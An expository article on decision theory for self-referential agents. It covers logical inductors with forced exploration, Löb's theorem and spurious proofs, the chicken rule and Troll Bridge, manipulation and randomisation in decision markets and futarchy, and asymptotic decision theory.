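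This works because, according to the day-k prices, X provides no information about which action the agent will take. Other useful facts may give the action away, and the agent cannot simply condition on those. The post borrows an idea from differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to published statistics to conceal facts about individuals. It replaces X with a blurred variable Y, which is independent of the action according to the day-k prices but otherwise keeps as much information as possible. The expected payoff of action a is then

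Σ Eₖ[U | A = a, E, Y = y] × Pₙ(Y = y | E),

where E means that the agent explores and the sum runs over the possible values y.

The post presented a theorem that, in a certain class of problems, an agent of this kind eventually does about as well as any agent that always takes the same action. But the theorem shows only that some logical inductor makes this possible. Its proof adds a rich trader who bids up the price of "the agent takes the best action", much as Garrabrant used one to keep the agent taking 5.

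The author later added a note that the article has "major flaws". The construction maximises how much Y reveals about X once the action is known, but the theorem and examples require Y to be informative about X by itself.

For instance, let Y be true when X "matches" the exploratory action, where true matches taking both boxes and false matches taking one. If X and the exploratory action are independent fair coin tosses, Y is independent of the action, and anyone who knows both Y and the action can work out X. Y therefore meets the original requirement perfectly, although Y alone reveals nothing about X. Suppose that X is false and the exploratory action is to take one box, so that they match. When the agent considers taking both boxes, it holds the match fixed, so it has to imagine that X is true and expects an extra million dollars that it will not get.

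Maximising the information that Y provides about X by itself would avoid this mistake. But the author concedes that a lot depends on which facts go into X, and that including a rich enough collection is not sufficient.

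## Spurious proofs, the chicken rule and Troll Bridge

An agent that acts only on what it can prove may also take five dollars when it could take ten. In the market version of this problem, the agent keeps a false belief about taking the ten because it never tests that belief. Here, the agent can validly prove that it gets nothing if it takes the ten.

### Löb's theorem

The problem comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for the claim that a sentence P has a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA). The theorem is:

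if PA proves (□P → P), then PA proves P.

The condition is that PA can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" (□P → P). By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only for sentences that it can prove anyway, even though mathematicians trust its proofs. Levine points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. Let P be 0 = 1. Then □P → P means that 0 = 1 has no proof, or equivalently that PA is consistent. So if PA could prove its own consistency, it could also prove that 0 = 1.

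Löb's theorem can turn an argument that looks circular into a valid proof. Levine's example is FairBot, a program that cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots play each other, each seems to need the other to cooperate first. But PA can verify that if "both FairBots cooperate" has a proof, each FairBot will find a proof that its opponent cooperates, and so will cooperate. By Löb's theorem, the sentence therefore has a proof, and both cooperate. In the five-and-ten problem, the same kind of argument leads to a bad result.

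### A proof that taking the ten pays nothing

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own code and the rules of the problem. Let A be the note it takes, 5 or 10, and let U be its payoff, which equals A. The agent spends a fixed time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

"if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y",

where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10.

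In logic, an "if" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If the agent takes 5, then "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true, simply because A is not 10. Now let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. The agent will find it and take 5, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. The agent's payoff is then 5, so the first half of P is true. The agent doesn't take 10, so the second half is true too.
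4. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true.

By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds one and takes 5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking will not correct it, because everything the agent has proved is true. (How long is long enough is hard to work out. Levine lists as an open problem how much longer the proof that Löb's theorem promises can be than the proof it starts from.)

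An agent that looked at short proofs first and acted on what it found would do better here, since it is very easy to prove that taking 10 pays 10. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that spurious proofs can be short too. In a more complicated environment, a spurious proof can skip complications that a genuine proof has to work through. A little uncertainty may not help either. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can run into the same trouble within that 95 per cent.

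### The chicken rule

In 2011 Vladimir Nesov suggested a remedy, now called the chicken rule, in which the agent immediately takes any action it proves it will not take. Vladimir Slepnev built an agent around this rule in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). UDT is updateless decision theory, a family of theories designed for Newcomb-like problems. The agent can ask an oracle whether PA proves any given sentence, so it never has to give up a search. It first checks whether the chicken rule applies. If not, it finds a provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest payoff.

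Suppose PA proved that taking 10 pays 0. PA also proves that taking 10 pays 10, so it would prove that the agent does not take 10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take 10, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA proves only truths, there is no such proof, and the agent takes 10 because it pays more.

The agent also takes one box in Newcomb's problem. PA can prove from the problem's code alone that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, because the predictor runs the agent's code. The chicken rule ensures that PA proves no other payoffs. Exploring agents failed on this problem when the predictor had the same beliefs as they did. This agent succeeds, but it needs an oracle and a problem simple enough to have provable payoffs.

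*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) showed that something like the chicken rule is unavoidable for a simple class of these agents. For each action, the agent asks the oracle about possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first that it can prove. Suppose it first asks whether taking 10 pays 0 and whether taking 5 pays 5. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take 10, PA would also prove that taking 10 pays 0. The agent would then record 0 for taking 10 and 5 for taking 5, so it would take 5. A proof that the agent doesn't take 10 would therefore make it not take 10, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

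The agent avoids this if it always asks about the highest possible payoff first. If it then proved that it won't take 10, it would record the highest payoff for taking 10, and so would have a reason to take it. Benson-Tilsen proved that no other order guarantees the best available payoff whatever the true payoffs are.

The rule is still unappealing, as Benson-Tilsen says, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. An agent able to edit its own code might not keep the rule.

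Forced exploration is a close relative of the chicken rule. Abram Demski (2019), in *Troll Bridge*, connects them through a series of variants:

| Rule | When the agent takes the action |
|---|---|
| Chicken rule | It proves that it won't take the action |
| Chicken rule for probabilities | It gives the action probability zero |
| ε-chicken | It gives the action a probability below ε |
| ε-exploration | A random draw with probability ε tells it to |

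The first two rules are the same if the agent gives probability zero to exactly the sentences it can disprove. The third extends the second to actions so unlikely that the agent has little experience of them. The fourth is much like the third, but its randomness comes from outside the agent instead of from the agent's own probabilities. The chicken rule lets the agent reason sensibly about every action, and exploration gives it experience of them.

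### Agents that don't need an explicit rule

With an oracle, the agent does not need a separate chicken rule. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (cousin_it, 2017) describes an agent that collects every provable sentence of the form "if I take this action, this outcome follows" and takes the action with the best outcome. If it could prove that it would not take 10, it could also prove that taking 10 leads to the best possible outcome, so it would take 10. In the comments, Demski calls this an implicit chicken rule.

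Another commenter, Benya Fallenstein, pointed out that such an agent may still find spurious proofs, but only harmless ones. Suppose the only possible outcomes are 5 and 10, and the agent breaks ties in favour of taking 10. It can prove that it will take 10, and therefore that taking 5 would also yield 10, but it still takes 10. In general, the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious proofs. Fallenstein's tutorial, *From halting oracles to modal logic*, translates the agent's code into provability logic, the logic of the symbol □. With finitely many actions and outcomes, an ordinary program can then in principle compute what the agent does.

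Jessica Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* gives a different solution, for agents that use conditional probabilities. If an agent is certain to take 5, its expected payoff from taking 10 is undefined. But if it has any chance of taking 10, it correctly expects 10 from doing so. Being certain to take 5 is therefore extremely unstable.

Taylor's agent asks an oracle which of two actions gives it the better chance of success. The oracle answers questions about programs that consult the oracle, so there may be more than one consistent set of answers. Taylor allows only sets that are limits of the answers the oracle gives when every action has some positive probability. In the five-and-ten problem, taking 10 is better at every step towards the limit, so it is also better in the limit. The agent takes 10 with certainty and never explores.

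Taylor compares this to trembling-hand equilibrium in game theory, which requires a player's strategy to make sense even if others have a tiny chance of making a mistake. The post proves that a suitable oracle exists for any finite set of programs. It leaves open whether the method can be combined with logical induction and whether a version of Troll Bridge would defeat the method.

### Troll Bridge

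The chicken rule works because PA is consistent, but the agent can't prove that PA is consistent. So the agent can't rule out that it will take an action just because it has proved that it won't. Sam Eisenstat devised a problem that exploits this, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. Demski presents it as a story about a troll, which he thinks came from Benson-Tilsen.

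An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses it for a dumb reason, such as a mistake in its logic. The agent can also wade through a stream, which is worse than crossing safely but better than being blown up. In the version for agents that rely on proofs, the payoffs are:

| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent crosses | +10 | −10 |
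| Agent does not cross | 0 | 0 |

The agent searches for proofs about the payoff of each action and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. Let P be the sentence "if the agent crosses, its payoff is −10". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that P has a proof, and that the agent crosses.
2. By its code, the agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing pays 10 or 0.
3. PA has therefore proved two different payoffs for crossing, which means it has proved that the agent does not cross.
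4. But the agent does cross, and PA can prove this too by following the agent's computation. So PA is inconsistent.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
6. So if P has a proof, P is true.

By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. The agent finds it, sees that not crossing pays 0, and stays off the bridge.

The decision not to cross is understandable, because an agent that needs proof cannot prove that the bridge is safe, but Demski objects to the reasoning behind it. The agent should be uncertain about what would happen if it crossed, yet it is sure that the bridge would blow up. It also seems to treat the consistency of arithmetic as something it could change by crossing.

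One commenter objected that the argument depends on what the agent does when it finds no useful proof. Demski replied that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on that detail, and that the troll can adapt its rule to the agent anyway.

### An agent that can take risks

Demski shows that an agent that uses probabilities still refuses to cross, although it should be able to cross as a calculated risk. If it thought there was a one per cent chance of being blown up, it would expect 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10, or 9.8, from crossing.

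In this version, the agent gives probability zero to anything that PA can disprove. It follows the chicken rule for probabilities, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff, staying put in a tie. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

Suppose again that P has a proof and that the agent crosses. Because P has a proof, the agent expects −10 from crossing, unless it assigns crossing a probability of zero, which leaves that expectation undefined. It expects 0 from staying put, so it wouldn't cross for the payoff. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge. So if P has a proof, P is true, and P is therefore provable, again by Löb's theorem.

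The size of the penalty hardly matters. If the penalty for being blown up were only 0.000001, crossing would be worthwhile even with a one in ten million chance of getting across safely. The agent still refuses, because it is certain that the bridge would blow up. This happens even if the agent doesn't see every logical consequence of its beliefs, as long as it believes the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one.

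### Years of safe crossings

Forced exploration, an obvious way out, fails if the troll treats exploration as a dumb reason for crossing because it is random. In this version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or if PA is inconsistent.

The proof is much the same. If the agent could prove that crossing on a particular day would give a payoff of −10, it would cross on that day only if it were exploring or its logic were inconsistent. The troll would blow up the bridge in either case.

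Demski reports that this also happens to a logical inductor that explores. It may cross the bridge safely for a long time and apparently learn that crossing is a good idea. Then one day it finds the proof and stops. (He leaves out the details of the argument for this case, which is more complicated.)

Suppose the agent explores on one per cent of days and crosses on half of those. While it also crosses by choice, it earns 0.99 × 10 − 0.005 × 10, or 9.85 a day on average. After it stops crossing by choice, it loses an average of 0.05 a day. Its past successes do not contradict the proof, because the proof is about later days. From then on it crosses only when exploring, and the troll blows up the bridge every time, so all its new evidence supports the mistaken conclusion.

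This describes LIEDT. LICDT, which goes only by what happens when it explores, would learn to expect −10 from crossing without needing the proof.

A plain reinforcement learner, which does no logical reasoning, can also fail to cross. Suppose the learner moves its estimate for crossing a tenth of the way towards each reward it gets. If its first estimate is −1, it crosses only when exploring, and its estimate falls to −1.9 after the first explosion. But if its first estimate is 1, it crosses by choice and gets 10. Its estimate climbs towards 10, and an exploratory crossing from there lowers it only to 8, so it keeps crossing.

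Demski therefore does not count the learner as an example of Troll Bridge. The learner's behavior depends on where it starts, while the agent that reasons logically must eventually lose confidence in the bridge. The troll could require the agent to have a record of good crossings before it crosses, but then no learner could ever build up that record. A learner that stayed away would be doing nothing wrong, like someone who keeps their hand out of a fire after being burned every time.

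### Whether the agent is being unreasonable

A commenter on Demski's post thought that the agent's reasoning was sane if restated slightly. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has then proved that its logic is consistent, which is possible only if the logic is inconsistent. The bridge would therefore blow up, so the agent should not cross.

Demski replied with an example from chess. A player sees a way to win in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, that a poor player would bungle the next moves, and that the plan would therefore fail. This reasoning is backwards, because the player has to work out what a move leads to before deciding whether it is a poor one.

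The commenter answered that skill can vary from day to day, so a player who has made foolish moves has reason to be careful. Demski agreed that it is reasonable to expect more mistakes after a move that looks foolish for independent reasons. He still rejected the inference when the move looks foolish only because the player expects mistakes to follow it.

He also conceded that the proof-based agent might be reasonable by this standard. It can't know that crossing is safe, and it never takes risks, so it has an independent reason to think that it would cross only if something had gone wrong. The agent with probabilities is allowed to take risks, so its only reason for thinking that crossing would be foolish is the circular argument.

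Another commenter argued that the agent is right about what kind of agent it is, and that anyone who knew its code and saw it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. A third accepted this reasoning for an observer but not for the agent, which needs to know what crossing would cause, separately from what it would reveal. Demski agreed with the third. He thinks the case against proof-based decision theory depends almost entirely on whether it is unreasonable for the agent to think it can control the consistency of PA. The theory's defenders say it is not unreasonable.

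Troll Bridge may also be too hard, and any agent that reasons about itself may be vulnerable to something like it. Demski takes this possibility seriously. He does not expect such cases to be common, and says they are not high on his list of concerns. He uses them because it is hard to tell how a theory of counterfactuals will behave in complicated situations, and an outlandish example can show what it does.

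### Loosening the grip of proofs

Löb's theorem applies because a proof that crossing is bad would make the agent refuse to cross. *Passing Troll Bridge*, a forum post that predates Demski's article, tries to break this link between proof and refusal for a logical inductor. In its version, the agent gets a utility of 1 for crossing safely, 0 for being blown up, and 0.5 for staying put.

In the standard algorithm, a trader's budget does not limit its purchases of a sentence that already has a proof, because buying those shares cannot lose money. A trader can wait for a proof and then buy the largest number of shares it can name. This purchase outweighs all the bets against the sentence, so the agent comes to believe it.

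The same loophole undermines Garrabrant's construction for the five-and-ten problem, in which a rich trader keeps the agent taking the five-dollar note. When a proof appears that taking the ten pays more, a small trader can bet enormously on it and outweigh the rich trader. According to *Passing Troll Bridge*, this invalidates the argument that different logical inductors may end up taking different notes. The loophole needs a proof, so it would not help if the ten-dollar note were in a sealed envelope.

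To fix this, the post limits how many shares a trader can buy or sell according to the trader's wealth, even when betting on a proved sentence. It then adds a rich trader who favours crossing. This trader starts buying when the market's expected payoff for crossing falls below 0.51, and would spend everything it has to keep that figure from falling below 0.505. The agent therefore prefers crossing to staying put, which has a payoff of 0.5.

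Traders who bet against crossing can sell shares in a safe crossing for at most 51 cents. If the agent explores on one per cent of days and crosses on half of them, these traders lose about 48 cents a share on average, because nearly every crossing is safe. They are unlikely to become rich enough to overpower the trader who favours crossing. Even if a proof appeared showing that the bridge would blow up, the agent would not believe it and would keep crossing, so the step that Löb's theorem needs fails.

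The result is no longer strictly a logical inductor, because some efficient traders could exploit its prices by placing rapidly growing bets on sentences that already have proofs. According to the post, all the properties proved in the original logical induction paper still hold, because their proofs use traders with more modest bets.

The argument also relies on an unproved variant of the "gambler's ruin" theorem (a gambler who keeps playing a losing game eventually goes broke). It assumes that news of explosions does not reach the market systematically sooner than news of safe crossings. The designer has to know that crossing is good to add the right trader, so the agent does not work this out for itself. The post's author calls the solution "horribly hacky" and expects the true solution to work without exploration.

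### Counterfactuals and proofs

Eisenstat thinks the agent is asking the wrong question. In his original problem, as in Troll Bridge, the agent starts from its action and infers that its proof search must have succeeded. He calls this "causally backwards", because the search causes the action. In a causal model, one imagines a different action by cutting the action's links to its usual causes and then following only its effects. He observes that there is not yet a good way to do the same thing in logic.

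The agent that always goes left, because only a cosmic ray could make it go right, makes a similar mistake with conditional probabilities. Demski regards proof-based agents as essentially evidential because, like EDT, they treat their own choice as an observation, adding it to what they know and seeing what follows.

Garrabrant had conjectured that proof length could distinguish genuine counterfactuals from spurious ones. Under this conjecture, if a short proof shows that an action leads to one outcome, and every proof that it leads to the opposite is much longer, then the first outcome would really happen. Eisenstat designed his problem as a counterexample. One action yields 5, and the other yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes the second action only if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that it yields 10.

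There is a short proof that if the agent takes the second action, it gets 0. PA also proves that the second action yields 10, but only by a spurious argument. That proof works through the agent's computation to show that it takes the first action, so anything follows from the assumption that it takes the second. Any such proof must be longer than the agent's maximum proof length, since otherwise the agent would find it and take the second action. Under the conjecture, 0 is therefore the real consequence, although PA is consistent and the action seems certain to yield 10. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed another way to use proof lengths, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that as well.

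Demski concludes that the chicken rule creates a dilemma. Agents need it, or something like it, to avoid spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, but it also makes them vulnerable to the troll. An agent without the rule would need another way to reject spurious proofs, perhaps a full theory of logical counterfactuals, and Demski warns that some proposed theories fail on variants of Troll Bridge.

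## Decision markets and the need to randomise

In the five-and-ten problem, the rich trader keeps its money because bets on an untaken action are void. Such bets are also void in a market that guides a decision, and the people betting can profit from this.

In a decision market, people bet on how each option would turn out. The decision maker then takes an option, usually the one with the best price, and cancels all bets on the others. The economist Robin Hanson proposed such markets in 1999 and later called governing by them "futarchy". The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), gives the example of Tesla's board deciding whether to fire Elon Musk. One market would predict the share price if he is fired, another would predict it if he stays, and the board would choose the option with the higher predicted price. Some organisations now use such markets. *Conditional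 Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, a report by the crypto investment firm Galaxy, counted 22 crypto organisations governed by decision markets in October 2026, with $50.5 million between them.

### Profiting from a false forecast

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that a forecaster can gain by misreporting when the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a company that will invest in either solar or wind power. The market currently gives solar a two in three chance of profit and wind a 40 per cent chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one in three.

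This market rewards improvements. The expert receives the score of the new forecast for the chosen option, minus the score of the old one. If a forecast gives profit a probability p, its score is

2 × (the probability it gave to what happened) − p² − (1 − p)².

An expert who could not influence the choice would get the highest expected score by being honest, but this expert's report determines which option the company takes.

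| Expert's report | Solar | Wind | Company invests in | Expert's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 33% | 40% | wind | 0 |
| Understates wind | 33% | 0% | solar | 0.22 |
| Overstates solar | 41% | 40% | solar | 0.21 |

An expert who honestly corrects the solar forecast earns nothing, because the company then invests in wind. If the expert instead claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar and the expert collects the reward for the solar correction. The lie loses the expert no money, because bets on wind are void when the company chooses solar. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* calls this kind of manipulation costless after the fact. The expert could also leave the wind forecast alone and lower the solar forecast only to 41 per cent, which keeps solar just ahead. Either way, the company has a one in three chance of a profit, when wind would have given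 it a 40 per cent chance.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule solves this problem if the decision rule is deterministic.

### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can make honesty the uniquely best policy only if every option has a positive chance of being chosen, whatever the final forecasts are. Suppose some option has no chance, and two experts disagree only about that option. Any given report then has the same expected score for both of them, so the same report is best for both, and it cannot be honest for both. (With a single expert there are exceptions, but only for special forecasts that a tiny change would turn into ordinary ones.)

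A positive chance is not enough without a change in the payments. Suppose the company takes the option with the better forecast 99 per cent of the time and the other one 1 per cent of the time. The honest expert now expects 0.002, because the company rarely tests the solar forecast. The expert who calls wind hopeless still expects about 0.217. To remove this advantage, Chen and colleagues divide each payment by the probability of the option that the company took. If R(a) is the probability of option a and S(a) is the expected score of the forecast for a, the expert expects

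Σ R(a) × S(a)/R(a) = Σ S(a).

The probabilities cancel, so the expert has the same incentives as when forecasting in separate markets that are all settled. Honesty now has an expected score of 0.22, compared with 0.21 for overstating solar and −0.10 for understating wind. Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare equally for every question if any question might be marked and those less likely to be marked count for more when they are.

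If the company invests in solar only 1 per cent of the time, it multiplies payments by 100. Suppose each point of score is worth $1,000. Correcting the solar forecast is then worth $222 on average, but 99 times in 100 the expert gets nothing. The one time in 100 that the company invests in solar, it pays the expert about $67,000 if the investment loses money, and the expert owes the company about $67,000 if it makes a profit. So the company needs a large reserve, and the expert has to put up a large deposit for a small expected gain. An organisation with many decisions could reduce the deposits by drawing lots so that only one market in a hundred counts. Traders would then be able to use the same money in all of them.

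The company must also be willing to take the worse option when the draw requires it. If that mistake would cost $10 billion, a 1 per cent chance of making it costs $100 million on average. A one-in-a-million chance costs $10,000, but payments are then multiplied by a million instead of 100, so the expert's $67,000 becomes about $667 million. Once the forecasts are in, the company has good reason to skip the draw, and experts who expect this have no reason to be honest about the option it would reject. Chen and colleagues concede that a promise to take bad options may not be credible.

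Other designs avoid the need to randomise. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) has experts forecast a proxy, something related to the outcome that can be observed whichever option the decision maker takes. For an investment in wind power, this might be the wind speed at the site. The decision maker can then always take the best option, provided a good proxy exists. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has at least two forecasters compete for a fixed total score, and the decision maker takes the option with the most optimistic forecast from any of them. In equilibrium this is the best option. A forecaster can't gain by steering the decision maker towards an option that is easy to predict, because its competitors would find that option easy to predict too.

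### Asking only for a recommendation

A company that doesn't need to know how every option would turn out can ask an expert which one is best and pay the expert a share of the profits. The expert then wants what the company wants, so the company can always follow the advice. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the company can also pay such an expert to reveal the recommended option's expected value and to forecast any private evidence the company will see before it acts, but nothing else.

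Rewarding any other detail of the forecast would give the expert a reason to recommend predictable options. Suppose the best option has ten equally likely outcomes and a bad option has one certain outcome. Under the quadratic score above, extended to ten outcomes, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.1 for the best option and 1 for the bad one, so the expert would recommend the bad option.

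The company can learn the expected value by selling the expert shares in the recommended project at rising prices. Suppose each share pays a dollar if the investment makes a profit, and the first costs one cent, the second two cents, and so on. An expert who recommends wind and gives it a 40 per cent chance of making a profit buys about 40 shares, which reveals the estimate, and expects to gain about $8. The expert would expect to gain only a little over $5 by recommending solar. The company learns nothing about solar except that the expert thinks it is no better than wind.

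The same approach works with several experts, but Oesterheld and Conitzer find that the mechanism must not let them sell shares short, because a short seller profits when the project does badly. The dishonest expert in the decision market made money this way, by betting against solar and then getting the company to invest in it.

### The dispute over conditional prices

Traders who do not try to influence the decision may still have reason to bid something other than what they think an option would achieve. In 2015, *Prediction Markets are Confounded* described a society that makes a bad choice under futarchy because its markets do not measure causal effects. Caspar Oesterheld argued in 2017 that futarchy implements evidential decision theory. Dynomight's article revived the argument. Suppose traders think a new chief executive would do slightly better than Musk, but have heard that the chair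 of Tesla's board may hate him enough to wreck the company. If she fires him, the rumour is probably true. The share price conditional on firing him could therefore be lower than the price conditional on keeping him, even though firing him would itself raise the share price.

Letting the market make the decision would stop the chair's motives from mattering, but the market can still choose the worse option. Dynomight gives an example with two coins. Coin A has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads. Coin B gives the same result on every flip, with a 59 per cent chance that it always lands heads and a 41 per cent chance that it always lands tails. People trade contracts that pay a dollar if a coin lands heads, and the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds bets on the other. A trader should pay more for B, because other traders may find out which way it lands. If they learn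 that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund.

Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed the nature of coin B a day before it closed. Before then, traders bid B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted. But the prices were accurate by the close, so they could still be used to choose the right coin.

A commenter on Dynomight's article argued that this is to be expected. A trader can safely overpay for an option only while it seems unlikely to win without good news. If the option were about to win anyway, the trader would sell. On this view, the prices of losing options may be wrong, but the market can still pick the best option.

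Dynomight's second version of the game shows that this defence can fail. Every day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the market immediately, and a 2 reveals coin B. The two events are equally likely to come first, so the fair price p of a contract on B satisfies

p = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41 × p),

where the last term is the refund if B turns out to be the tails kind. This gives a price of about 74 cents. Contracts on A cost 60 cents, so if the market closes before the reveal, the organiser flips the worse coin. That costs only one percentage point here, but the organiser would make the same choice if A had a 70 per cent chance of heads.

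In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that both games produce badly biased prices. He says the bias arises when new information arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. He says he has discussed this problem since 1999, and that organisers can avoid it by announcing shortly beforehand when the decision will be made and letting insiders trade. If nobody knows when the decision will come, organisers can hold a new market just before each possible moment, with "wait" as a third option. In the coin game, that market would compare B's 59 per cent with A's 60.

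Hanson also suggests, in *Decision Selection Bias*, that a futarchy randomly reject about 5 per cent of the proposals it would otherwise accept. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a proposal, and it does less harm than randomly adopting bad ones. A commenter asked whether bets would have to be limited to the random cases, and it seems they would. If market prices favour 50 of 100 proposals, the futarchy rejects the other 50 deliberately and about 2.5 at random, so only one rejection in 21 is random. The price conditional on rejection would still mostly reflect the deliberate rejections.

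Other critics argue that traders can create the bias themselves, even when the market makes the decision. Suppose a statue would lower national welfare by 5, and welfare is otherwise 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, which are equally likely. If traders believe that approval would mean an 80 per cent chance of good times and rejection a 20 per cent chance, they expect welfare of 85 with the statue and 60 without it, so the market approves the statue even though it lowers welfare. But if the market would approve the statue in good and bad times alike, approval is no longer evidence of good times, and the prices should return to 70 with the statue and 75 without it. The bias can last only if the final decision still tells traders something they didn't know when they traded. That may be common when each trader has a little private information, so Hanson's remedies depend on how much of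 that information becomes public before trading closes.

There is little field evidence. *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* describes a 2025 contest run by Optimism, a blockchain network, in which play-money markets and an expert council each picked five projects for grants meant to increase the value of assets deposited on the network. According to Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, the markets' picks grew more than the council's over about three months, but trends that predated the grants seem to explain the growth. The markets also greatly overestimated growth. A commenter on Optimism's findings put the predicted growth at about $239 million and the actual growth at about $31 million. The contest was too small to settle the dispute, but it shows why it matters to distinguish a grant's effect from a project's total growth. A market on how much a project will grow if it gets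 a grant favours projects that would grow anyway. Finding the projects that a grant would help most also requires an estimate of how much each would grow without the grant.

### Traders that do not choose what to report

A trader in a logical inductor is a fixed rule and doesn't choose its trades to maximise profit. The pool contains every efficiently computable rule, so it includes honest ones whether or not honesty is most profitable, and nobody has to design payments to encourage them. Forced exploration therefore works without multiplying any payments, even though the agent explores on only a small fraction of days.

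Human traders need better terms than a mechanical rule, which bets regardless. They could earn interest elsewhere on money tied up in bets that will probably be void. They may also care about the decision itself, though Chen and colleagues assume they do not. Suppose bets settle only in a random 1 per cent of cases, payments are not raised to compensate, and the decision follows the prices in the rest. A contractor who would make a million dollars from a favourable decision could then lose up to $99 million on bets when they settle and still not lose money on average.

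In other ways, self-interest helps. Imagine that the company makes the same energy decision every day, with no random draw, and that a trader holds the price of wind at zero while selling overpriced solar contracts. The price of solar soon falls to its true value of 33 cents, so the manipulation stops being profitable and a self-interested trader has no reason to continue it. Others could then buy wind contracts cheaply, borrowing money if necessary, and push the price above 33 cents so that the company invests in wind and they collect an average of 40 cents a contract. But a rule in a logical inductor's pool cannot borrow, and a rich rule can hold wind at zero forever because it loses no money by doing so.

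## Other ways to form beliefs about actions

An agent that explores must sometimes take an action it expects to be worse, and so must an organisation that draws lots between its options. Two proposals are meant to avoid this. In asymptotic decision theory, the agent compares models of its environment, which it can evaluate even for actions it never takes. The subjective theory of counterfactuals instead restricts what an agent may believe about actions it doesn't take.

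Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* describes a simpler scheme that shows why a new kind of price is not enough. ("Garrabrant inductor" is another name for a logical inductor.) Each trader receives a possible action as input and bets on what will happen if the agent takes it. The market therefore has a separate set of prices for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected payoff. But the scheme scores traders only on their bets about the action the agent actually takes. As long as the agent takes 5 in the five-and-ten problem, a trader's bets about taking 10 have no effect on its score. Benson-Tilsen expects the scheme to suffer from spurious counterfactuals and offers it only as a baseline.

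### Models that take an agent as input

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT), which dates from 2016, starts with a finite list of models. Each model is a function F that takes a strategy s and returns a payoff F(s) between zero and one, possibly with some randomness. In the five-and-ten problem, a model might return 0.5 for "always take 5" and 1 for "always take 10". Anyone can run the function, so bets on F(s) settle whether or not the agent ever follows s. A rich trader who held the price of F(s) too low would lose money.

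On day n the agent goes through three steps:

1. It puts itself into each model and compares the result with the payoff it really expects. It drops the model F unless |Eₙ[F(agent)] − Eₙ[Uₙ]| < δₙ, where δₙ is a tolerance that shrinks towards zero.
2. For each surviving model, it considers an optimiser, which is a program that follows whichever strategy s has the highest Eₙ[F(s)].
3. It picks the model whose optimiser has the highest expected payoff in that model, and does what that optimiser does.

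Suppose the list contains two models of the five-and-ten problem. Both return 0.5 for taking 5, but one returns 1 for taking 10 and the other returns 0. While the agent takes 5, both models predict its payoff correctly, so both pass the filter. The agent follows the optimistic one and takes 10. If the ten-dollar note were worthless, the optimistic model would fail the filter and the agent would go back to taking 5. The agent tries the untested action without a rule forcing it to, because it always acts on the most optimistic model that still fits.

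ADT can also solve Agent Simulates Predictor, where agents that explore learn to take both boxes. The right model substitutes the strategy it receives into both the predictor's forecast and the agent's choice, so it calculates a payoff of a million dollars for "always take one box" and a thousand for "always take both". An agent that settles on this model takes one box.

### Where the method fails

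Optimism is safe only if the list of models is finite. Suppose a button always gives an electric shock, but for every number k the list has a model in which the button gives k shocks and then a reward at every later press. After 1,000 shocks, there is still a model in which the next press brings a reward, so the agent never stops pressing. One suggested fix is to penalise more complicated models. The agent also chooses each day's action separately, so it cannot plan a sequence of actions.

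A predictor that targets the agent's decision procedure causes a different problem. Suppose the agent chooses between a plain box and a shiny one, whose looks it values at $10. The predictor works out which box this particular procedure will take and puts $1,000 in the other. If the agent takes the shiny box with probability s, always taking the plain box would earn 1,000 × s dollars on average, and always taking the shiny one would earn 10 + 1,000 × (1 − s). The agent shifts towards whichever strategy would earn more, so s settles at 0.505, where each would earn $505. The agent never finds the $1,000 and averages only $5.05, from the shiny box's looks. It correctly estimates what each fixed strategy would earn but can't earn that much itself.

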